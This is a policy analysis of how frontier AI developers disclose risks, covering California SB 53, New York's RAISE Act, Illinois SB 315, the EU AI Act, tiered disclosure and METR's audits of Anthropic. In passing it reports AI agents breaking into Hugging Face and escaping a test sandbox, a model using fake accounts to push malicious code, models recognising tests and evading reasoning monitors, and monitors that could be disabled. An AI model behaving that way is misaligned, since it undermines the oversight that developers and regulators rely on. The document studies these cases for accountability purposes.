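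The earliest way for a company to keep information back is to influence what research gets done, because no investigator can later uncover a study that nobody carried out. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* describes how the tobacco industry paid for decades for "evidence" that would cast doubt on the harm from smoking. It raises a similar concern about AI, because the companies do a large share of AI safety research and have become less open about what they find. That large share is not in itself sinister, since few others have access to the models. But it means a company can choose not to study an awkward question, and no one outside can study it instead.

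The most familiar way companies keep information back is by controlling who sees their results. For about fifty years, tobacco companies concealed data showing that their products were harmful, according to *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023). In 2004, New York's attorney general sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that it had held back unfavourable trials of the antidepressant Paxil in children. The company settled without admitting wrongdoing. Doctors who read only the published trial could not know what was missing, and readers of an AI model's report are in a similar position when the developer chooses which evaluations to include.

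A company can also try to discredit evidence that is already public. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Inside A Plan To Use AI To Amplify Doubts About The Dangers* summarises a *Guardian* investigation of a risk analyst whose work the chemical lobby has backed. He was developing an AI tool to search pollution studies for cases where he thought researchers had mistaken correlation for causation. Researchers do make that mistake, and the analyst said he aimed to remove "propaganda" from the field. Some health experts were alarmed because a tool applied mainly to findings that an industry dislikes could weaken trust in sound research as well as bad research.

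To avoid recognition of the cancer risk from smoking, cigarette executives decided at a December 1953 meeting to ask for more evidence instead of attacking the scientific findings directly. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* contrasts them with AI executives, who have warned loudly about existential risk, as cigarette executives never did about cancer. AlgorithmWatch regards those warnings as a strategy too.

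The contrast weakens the tobacco analogy but does not refute it. A company can speak freely about dangers several years away while saying little about an incident last month. Alarming statements may also impress investors. A regulator should therefore not assume that a company that is open about large risks is equally open about its own conduct.

Ezell and Bucknall list seven types of remedy, including risk assessments by outsiders, protection for people who report risks, and compulsory experiments. Some of them would have opposite effects. Limiting confidentiality would make more documents public, while expanding legal privileges would let a company keep certain documents out of court. Expanding privileges makes sense if companies avoid investigating their own faults for fear of creating evidence against themselves. Lawmakers would have to decide whether it is worse for companies to hide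 their studies or to avoid doing them.

Without such remedies, the facts may still come out, but late. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that litigation eventually exposed what the tobacco companies knew, after devastating consequences for public health.

### What companies can lose by being open

Companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy too. A training method may cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop but take a competitor only a few weeks to copy. In 2023 Anthropic said it rarely published research on capabilities because it did not want to speed up AI progress. This policy also protected its business, and outsiders could not tell which motive mattered more.

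Companies keep some information back because publishing it would be dangerous. When Mythos Preview found software flaws that nobody had yet repaired, Anthropic sent the details privately to those who could fix them. Publishing the full list would have been transparent, but it would also have helped criminals exploit the flaws. Results on biological weapons raise the same problem, and human vulnerability to such weapons can't be fixed with a software update.

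Model weights are the most valuable thing to steal. A thief who copies them gets the model without paying to train it and without the developer's controls on its use. Disclosure rules rarely require companies to hand over weights, but a description of where a company trains its models and how it guards them could help someone reach the weights. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which argues for more reporting to regulators, says that protecting the reported information from adversaries is critical.

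Two cases from October 2026 illustrate the threat. In one, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of secretly installing a recording device in a company conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that the company found the device on 30 September, plugged into the back of a television. Officials described an effort to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. The criminal complaint did not explain what the recordings were for, and the engineer later pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by Ifeng.

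In the other case, a security startup called Cathedral said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in less than twelve hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party software. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude, and said Cathedral had overstated the risk.

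Neither case involved information that a company had given to a regulator, and no one showed that weights had been stolen in either. The cases still give the companies' argument some narrower support, because the alleged spy already had a job at OpenAI and Cathedral's agents came through a supplier's product. Every auditor with a company pass and every agency with a copy of the files adds another possible route of the same kind. But both companies were exposed while keeping their secrets to themselves. A regulator with good security might add little to a risk that is already high, though a careless one could add a great deal.

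Fear of lawsuits is the companies' least sympathetic reason for keeping information back, but it affects what they write down. A frank report of a near miss could become evidence in court, and a developer that reports more than its rivals may look more dangerous than they do. Kolt and colleagues note that developers may refuse to take these risks without assurance that competitors will take them too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that careful companies could reduce their exposure to lawsuits by publishing their safety practices and having someone independent verify them. A company with poor practices would have little to gain from doing so.

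### Different details for different recipients

Most of these objections are to particular readers seeing the information. A developer can tell a government about a dangerous capability without telling its competitors how to train a model that has it. Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, based a reporting scheme on this principle, which is often called tiered disclosure. For cybersecurity, the scheme would work roughly as follows.

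| Category | Examples | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Training data and hardware; locations of data centres; known flaws in the software used | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Results of security tests; dangerous capabilities; reports of stolen weights | Government, participating developers and independent experts |
| Safeguards | Encryption, access controls and staff screening | Government, participating developers and independent experts |

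Developers would receive information only if they contributed some, which gives them a reason to join. Reports to other developers could leave out the company's name, although Kolt and colleagues admit that readers might guess it from the tests described. Readers would often guess correctly because there are so few frontier developers. Companies might also pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith.

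A law could add "safe harbours", which protect a company from liability arising from what it reports. These would reduce the legal risk of reporting, but they would need to cover only the report and not the underlying misconduct. If they covered both, a company could escape the penalty for a breach by confessing to it, and the deterrence condition would fail.

Some developers had promised a simple form of tiering by July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than those of the company's second safety level. Google DeepMind wrote in its framework that it "aims to share information" with appropriate authorities if a model reached a critical level and posed an unmitigated material risk. Under this wording, the company would decide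 whether the risk was material and whether its own measures had dealt with it.

*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* quotes voluntary commitments that leave similar room for judgement. Developers may withhold facts from the public if publication would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". A company is badly placed to judge that balance, because it bears the commercial cost while the public receives most of the benefit. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body of frontier developers, wants reporting channels to be "precisely scoped" and tailored to specific impacts.

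Tiered disclosure, which gives more sensitive information to fewer people, is best at reducing the harm that disclosure can cause. In Ding's model, when laboratories can report confidentially as well as publicly, some of the advanced ones choose the confidential channel, and rivals respond less often to each public warning. Tiering can also restrict trade secrets and instructions for weapons to the few people who need them.

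Confidential reporting does much less to ensure that reports are true, because fewer people can notice a false statement made in confidence. Kolt and colleagues suggest penalties for misreporting and approved auditors to detect it. They also expect the categories of information to overlap. For example, a technique for making a model follow instructions is a safeguard, but it may also make the model more useful, so its developer could fairly object to sharing it with competitors.

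Kolt and colleagues would also require the government bodies that receive reports to have technical expertise, the legal authority to act, independence, and the ability to protect the information. An agency that could store a report safely but not understand it would take on a security risk for no benefit. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that governments will need time and talent to meet all these requirements.

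The government bodies they name are American and British. A Chinese regulator would be excluded from an American company's scheme, as would an American regulator from DeepSeek's. Tiering can give a home government the information it needs to enforce its own rules, but it gives treaty partners no more information than they already had.

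## What do disclosure laws oblige companies to reveal?

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose information about their models. California's law and the EU's are in force, while New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. All four use a simple form of tiered disclosure, with some documents for the public and others for an authority only.

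California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) dates from September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run and later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework describing how it sets capability thresholds, what precautions it takes and how it manages catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

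New York's law uses nearly the same wording. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds a register in which large developers must list themselves, their main owners and their contacts before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Illinois's SB 315 closely follows the other two states' definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its main addition is a yearly independent audit, which the California and New York laws do not require, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes the Illinois law's reporting duties, and Carahsoft, a technology reseller, lists its penalties.

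The safety duties in the EU's AI Act apply from a lower compute threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP. Companies can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. The European Commission, which enforces the duties through its AI Office, gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

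| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue over $500 million | The same, if the model has a link to New York | The same thresholds as California | Providers of models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10²⁵ FLOP |
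| Public documents | Safety framework; a report on each new model at release | The same | The same | Summary of training data; safety summaries where needed to limit risk |
| Confidential reports | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use; incidents | The same | The same | Safety framework; detailed report on each model put on the market; incidents |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
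| Reports on internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the regulator accepts | Regular summaries | No separate periodic report; lifelong risk assessment, with disputed scope |
| Power to inspect | None in the law | None in the law | Yearly independent audit | Commission can demand documents and evaluate models |
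| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Text or summary | AGORA | New York State Senate | Morrison Foerster; Illinois Senate GOP; Carahsoft | Kwon and Casper; Stan |

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million. If that company stood to gain €100 million from a breach, the maximum fine would deter it once the chance of detection exceeded one in three. A state could fine a developer for several violations at once, and a public lawsuit would also harm the developer, but neither brings the American penalties close to the EU's.

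### What counts as an incident

SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a "critical safety incident" narrowly, so the states' deadlines are less strict than they look. The term covers catastrophic harm, as well as death or injury caused when someone tampers with or steals a model's weights or when the developer loses control of the model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher.

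In the best-known AI incident of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. No deaths, injuries or damage near $1 billion were reported, so under these definitions OpenAI would have had to report the intrusion only if the agents' behaviour met the test for deception.

The EU's code is broader. Kwon and Casper point out that it requires developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches even if they never release the model. But companies may still fail to report. In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the AI Act required.

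The starting point of a deadline can matter as much as its length. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours can also start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. OpenAI's staff noticed agents reaching the internet weeks before its leaders understood what was happening. In such a case, New York's wording gives a regulator a better argument that the deadline started running when the staff noticed, although a court would have to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's.

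### Duties that begin at release

Many disclosure duties borrow from product law, in which a company makes something, tests it and then sells it. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a model when it "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deploying it.

Under this definition, Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview for 42 days without the company having to publish a report on it. The duty would have arisen only when Anthropic gave partners access, and it published its system card that day. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts would not have required a report, because OpenAI published the model's output without giving anyone access to the model. The research models that OpenAI trained in May and June and never meant to release would not have required one either.

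China's rules also leave out models that companies use only internally. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering such a service. The exemption makes sense for rules that deal largely with the content people see, but it means a Chinese developer could run its best model in-house for years without having to report it to anyone under these measures.

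California and New York try to fill the gap with separate duties on internal use. A developer must explain in its framework how it reviews risks before deploying a model or deciding to "use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper object that neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of users, the length of use or how much the company relies on the results. The developer has to decide which meaning applies, at least until a regulator or court disagrees.

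The confidential summaries could also come too late. They are due every three months, but Anthropic used Mythos Preview for only 42 days before announcing it, so a developer could start using a model widely and announce it between two summaries. The duty is to summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that carried out no assessment would have nothing to summarise, though it might then be breaking its own framework.

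Internal models also change between reports. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February, adding tools and training it on company data. By March the system may be far more capable, but the company can treat each change as too small to matter. The EU's code requires a new assessment when changes have "materially undermined" the earlier case for safety, but again the developer is the first to judge whether they have.

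### The EU's research exemption

The EU is now testing whether its law applies to models inside a company. Its inquiries concern the Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's three cases, all of which happened during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

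The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers these tests. The Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, said experts had not agreed how far the AI Office can act against an unreleased model, because the Act is built around products entering a market.

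Kwon and Casper describe a possible way around the exemption. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use". One of its recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law, says that a general-purpose model built into such a system should count as on the market. A model connected to a company's code and tools for everyday work could then fall under the Act even if no customer used it.

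This argument works best for agents that already do a company's routine research and engineering. It is weaker for the incidents that prompted the inquiries, because those agents were taking part in security tests. The Commission could more easily argue that a developer's duty to manage risk covers testing models as well as selling them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

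As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg reported that it could do so in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the companies' replies.

Even if the Commission wins the argument about scope, some of its strongest powers would have little effect on an internal model, though a fine would still hurt the company. The Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market, but the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was never on that market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider could also say it had fixed the problem, or had shut down one model and switched to another. Pandit wants regulators to specify which precautions they could require, such as cutting off internet access until a company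 has dealt with a safety problem.

### Trust without much verification

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which preceded SB 53, recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends that approach and advises California on carrying it out.

Its argument is that lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but serious harm may come first if they wait for better evidence. Companies have much of the expertise needed to manage the risks. SB 53 therefore lets them design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those precautions, and leaves government bodies to check the claims. Lawmakers can use what they learn to write better rules.

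Fixed standards can go out of date quickly. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies report internal models' scores on two tests of AI research and coding ability, but note that the best models may soon score too high for the tests to distinguish them. A law that named those tests might need amending within a year or two. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty, which makes voluntary promises enforceable.

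But the company writes the framework and can change it, as Anthropic did with its weapons threshold in May 2026. SB 53 allows a large developer to make a material change of this kind if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders can criticise the change, but the law gives no official the power to reject it.

The company also reports on its own compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify what companies report. Enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exception is fair to executives whose staff misinformed them, but it means a company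 can give a regulator a false assurance without breaking the law.

The Carnegie report overstates how well governments can verify companies' claims under SB 53. The confidential reports are summaries, and the law gives officials no right to see the tests behind them. The Carnegie report does acknowledge that California needs a stronger evaluation system and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also recommends that the state prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make a quarterly report out of date before anyone reads it.

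Finding people to do the checking may be difficult. Since working on the Carnegie report, one writer has joined the California office that receives developers' reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves suggest that the state has to recruit from the same small group of experts as the companies it oversees.

Much of the disagreement between Carnegie and Americans for Responsible Innovation is about what will follow SB 53. Carnegie treats the law as a first step, and states have already gone further. Illinois added audits within a year, and New York's regulator may add reporting requirements without a new law. If Congress adopted SB 53 as a national standard and barred states from going beyond it, such improvements could stop.

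In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that the draft would override some state laws. Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

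The burden of proof matters especially for unreleased models. If the government has to prove imminent danger, it needs evidence that the developer holds. If the developer has to show that a model is safe enough before using or releasing it, missing evidence counts against the developer. Requiring proof from the government helps protect against arbitrary bans, but it works poorly unless the government has a right to inspect. Testing models before release would give the government more evidence, at least about the models it tests.

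### What a useful report would contain

The state laws barely specify what a summary of internal risks must contain. One developer could send detailed measurements, while another could send two paragraphs concluding that its risks are low. Researchers have tried to fill this gap with reporting guides.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, proposes a single format for reports under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's code. It recommends a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, with an argument that this use is safe. Under that rule, a report on Mythos Preview would have been due around 24 February, when staff gained access, instead of at the next quarterly date. To limit the work, companies could focus the report on their most capable or most dangerous internal model. They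 would share signs that an employee might misuse a model mainly with regulators, in confidence.

Charnock and colleagues ask more specific questions, such as how a company's internal models compare with its public ones, and what share of the computing power it uses to run models in-house goes to the internal ones. They ask whether agents usually work unsteered for minutes, hours or days, and whether the company has deliberately tried to make a model fool its monitors, for example by fine-tuning it to do so. They also ask how many employees can use the model and which uses are forbidden, such as letting a model change its own weights. Companies would report test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first.

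Specific answers are harder to fake than general ones. "We maintain strong human oversight" could describe almost any company. If a developer writes that experts review 80% of changes to its training process, an employee can recognise a false figure, and an auditor can check a sample and compare the figure with last quarter's. A ban on misleading statements is therefore much easier to enforce against specific claims.

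Companies may still resist disclosure. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality cannot stop a regulator from finding a company's practices worrying, but they argue that disclosing problems is in the company's interest because it can fix them before they grow. That may be true of dangerous mistakes, though a developer can fix those without telling anyone. It has less reason to volunteer that its agents run for days with little supervision if this is profitable and has not yet caused trouble.

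### What outsiders have learned so far

Companies publish frameworks and long reports on released models, but California exempts the confidential summaries and incident reports from its public records law. The state's first annual report on incidents is due from January 2027 and will contain only anonymised, combined information. New York's first is due a year later. The public therefore had no official count of the incidents that companies reported throughout SB 53's first year.

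California has reason to withhold incident reports from the public, since a report could describe a weakness that has not been fixed. A combined report can still show whether companies are reporting any incidents, though an empty one might only mean that the definition of a reportable incident is too narrow.

The EU has more powers and a more visible record of using them. Its inquiries have revealed a missing incident report and two sets of inadequate voluntary documents. But four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings over the summer's incidents. Limited capacity may be part of the reason. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the evaluation unit. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office already has the legal powers but needs political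 backing, money and technical expertise.

### Attaching duties to the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the developer as a whole, which could avoid some arguments about release. A company would have duties because of its size or activities, whether or not it sold a particular model. It might have to keep records, protect model weights and report on all its frontier work, including experiments that never become products.

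SB 53 requires companies to report on a new model only when they release it, but their duties to provide a safety framework and confidential summaries do not depend on a release. New York's register goes a little further by identifying which companies the regulator should watch, although, as Kwon and Casper note, it does not show what models they have. A confidential list of each company's most capable internal models, updated when staff start using a new one, would help more than the register alone.

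The states classify a developer as large by its revenue, which leaves out a company with billions from investors and few sales. If such a company trained an enormous model and used it only for research, it would still have to report critical incidents in California. But it would not have to publish a framework or send summaries about internal use, which are the duties most relevant to a company that releases nothing.

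A threshold based on research spending or total compute would cover that company. It could also cover a large business that spends heavily on harmless AI research, so a law might combine spending with evidence of frontier training. Compute thresholds have weaknesses too, but a company that spends billions on chips is easier to find than a single model on its servers.

Under company-wide disclosure duties, a developer could not avoid reporting just by postponing a release. There would still be arguments about scope, because a developer could move work to a subsidiary or partner, and regulators would have to decide which internal experiments deserved attention.

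### How far one jurisdiction's law can reach

Anyone can read a safety framework that a company publishes to comply with California law. Officials in Brazil or Japan can use it, without passing their own law, to ask why a local product lacks the same precautions and to compare different developers' promises. Large developers also have a reason to write one document that satisfies several authorities, as Maheshwari and colleagues suggest for internal-use reports.

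Other governments can read the disclosures made under SB 53, and they can also pass similar laws. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, promoted it as a model for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York and Illinois have followed. The EU can reach foreign companies more directly, because they must meet its rules if they offer models there. According to Constantin, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Office had sent its first requests for information to providers of the most advanced models around the world.

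Confidential information is much less likely to reach foreign governments. SB 53 lets California share incident reports with its legislature and governor, the federal government and state agencies. It does not mention foreign governments, or list the summaries about internal use among the documents California may share. New York may share both the reports and the summaries with "other governmental entities", but its law does not specify whether these can be foreign. Companies may also redact public documents to protect trade secrets or American national security, so foreign governments often will not see the details they most want.

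Market power also has limits. The EU has little leverage over a developer with no European business. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. California's law has no similar clause, but the state's attorney general would have trouble collecting a penalty from a Chinese company with no American offices or assets.

If an American and a Chinese developer each keep their strongest model in-house, the American company may have to send California a confidential summary, but China's 2023 rules require nothing comparable from the Chinese company. The Chinese government has no right to read that summary, and the American government gets no equivalent from China. Each government could suspect that the other country's company is ahead, and neither set of disclosure rules would let it check.

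## How much can outside auditors and inside whistleblowers establish?

Auditors and employees can get closer to the evidence than officials who read only a developer's summary. An auditor sees what the company agrees, or is legally required, to show. An employee may see much more, but can lose a job or valuable shares by talking about it.

### What each level of access can prove

An evaluator with the least access can only send a model questions and read its answers, much as a customer would. That can be enough to prove that the model can do something harmful. If it writes a working attack on a piece of software, the evaluator can show that the attack works without seeing the company's files. A refusal or a wrong answer proves much less, because a filter may have blocked the request or the evaluator may not have found the right wording.

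A company can let evaluators query a version of its model without safeguards, so that no filter affects the answers. Evaluators then learn roughly what someone who stole the weights could get from the model. They can also compare this version with the normal one to learn how much protection the safeguards add. But they still can't tell from the answers whether the model is deliberately performing below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

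Evaluators can learn from the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer, which sometimes include remarks that the task looks like a test. Evaluators who also have the weights can train the model further to bring out abilities it did not show, or trace and alter the calculations inside it. These methods give the best available evidence that a model cannot do something, although a better method may later show that it can.

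Auditors need documents and interviews to learn how a company behaves, because even a model's weights don't show this. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations with its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious disclosure in the company's August 2026 risk report. An evaluator querying the public version of Claude during those eleven months could not have noticed the lapse.

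In January 2024, outside evaluators could usually do little more than send queries to a model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, published that month by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, argued that such evaluators miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger, and cannot trace the failures they do find to a cause. An evaluator with access to the weights can calculate which changes to an input make a forbidden answer more likely, instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results. To reduce the risk of theft, they suggested that auditors work through restricted interfaces or on secure premises, so that the weights never leave the company.

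Since then, METR has gained access mainly to documents and people. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied an unredacted report, a draft of its internal review, written answers and interviews with staff. When METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it could read five passages withheld from the public and had answers to more than two dozen questions. In February 2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a wider pilot that examined the agents companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the results.

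METR also favours periodic assessments of a whole company over tests of a single model at release. In one example of this broader approach, its researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, according to a June progress report by METR (2026). But nobody was monitoring the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A model has to do such planning in its written reasoning, where the monitors would have caught it almost immediately. METR therefore concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to beat. Questioning Claude could not have established either the weakness or the reason it mattered less than it seemed to.

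### METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models as of 15 July. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, as "low", up from "very low" in February. The report mostly covers two models, Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic has no plans to release.

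Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company's controls would probably limit the harm from several other forms of misalignment. Anthropic acknowledges in the public version that its monitoring does not cover all use of agents and can be disabled in simple ways. It left out the specific weaknesses to keep them out of search engines and the training data of future models.

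Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after the company's comments.

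METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because METR thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples in the internal version, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

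The reviewers were also not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. This is because someone reading a company's report can find gaps in its argument, but not experiments that the company ran and left out, or never thought to run. Much of the report's evidence also comes from tests of the models' behavior, which a misaligned model might pass.

Agreement that rests on a model's limited capability goes out of date quickly. By 1 September METR had evaluated a successor, Mythos 5.1. The main reason for accepting the verdict on one model, its limited capability, becomes weaker with each new model. Evidence about monitoring and training would have to replace it, and METR found that evidence inadequate.

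METR had earlier agreed with a company's conclusion without accepting its evidence. In May it reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the company relied on a small staff survey with loosely framed questions and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the claim on that evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

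### What employee-like access added

On 15 October, five days before the misalignment review came out, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

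On 5 November, METR published its first results under high access, which concerned the speed of AI research. Anthropic had written in its public report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. It was less certain in its private report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

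No one has shown that the public statement was inaccurate, but it didn't tell readers how close the judgment was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A regulator who saw only the public version would have had little reason to ask whether they had crossed it.

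The public still cannot check METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, explaining that it did not want confidential details to help rivals move faster. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists the kinds of evidence METR could and could not discuss. It adds that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted material, which had several plausible readings. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

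### Models that recognise a test

Some problems would remain even if a company showed auditors everything. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by experts under Yoshua Bengio, warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), found that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

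In March, METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was already about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. METR (2026) thought this awareness might weaken the tests behind Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was well aligned. Among the limitations in its August report, Anthropic says that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

Well-informed parties can disagree about why a model did well on a test. In one test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. The institute and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether the newer models had been trained better or had recognised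 the test. Both explanations predict the same good scores, so more tests of the same kind would not show which is right.

A long series of clean results can be little more informative than one if dangerous models pass by recognising tests. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and a test catches half of dangerous models. After one clean result, the chance falls to about 5.3%. If a second test independently catches half of the dangerous models the first missed, another clean result lowers the chance to about 2.7%. But if those models passed the first test because they recognise tests, they will also pass the second, and the chance stays at about 5.3%.

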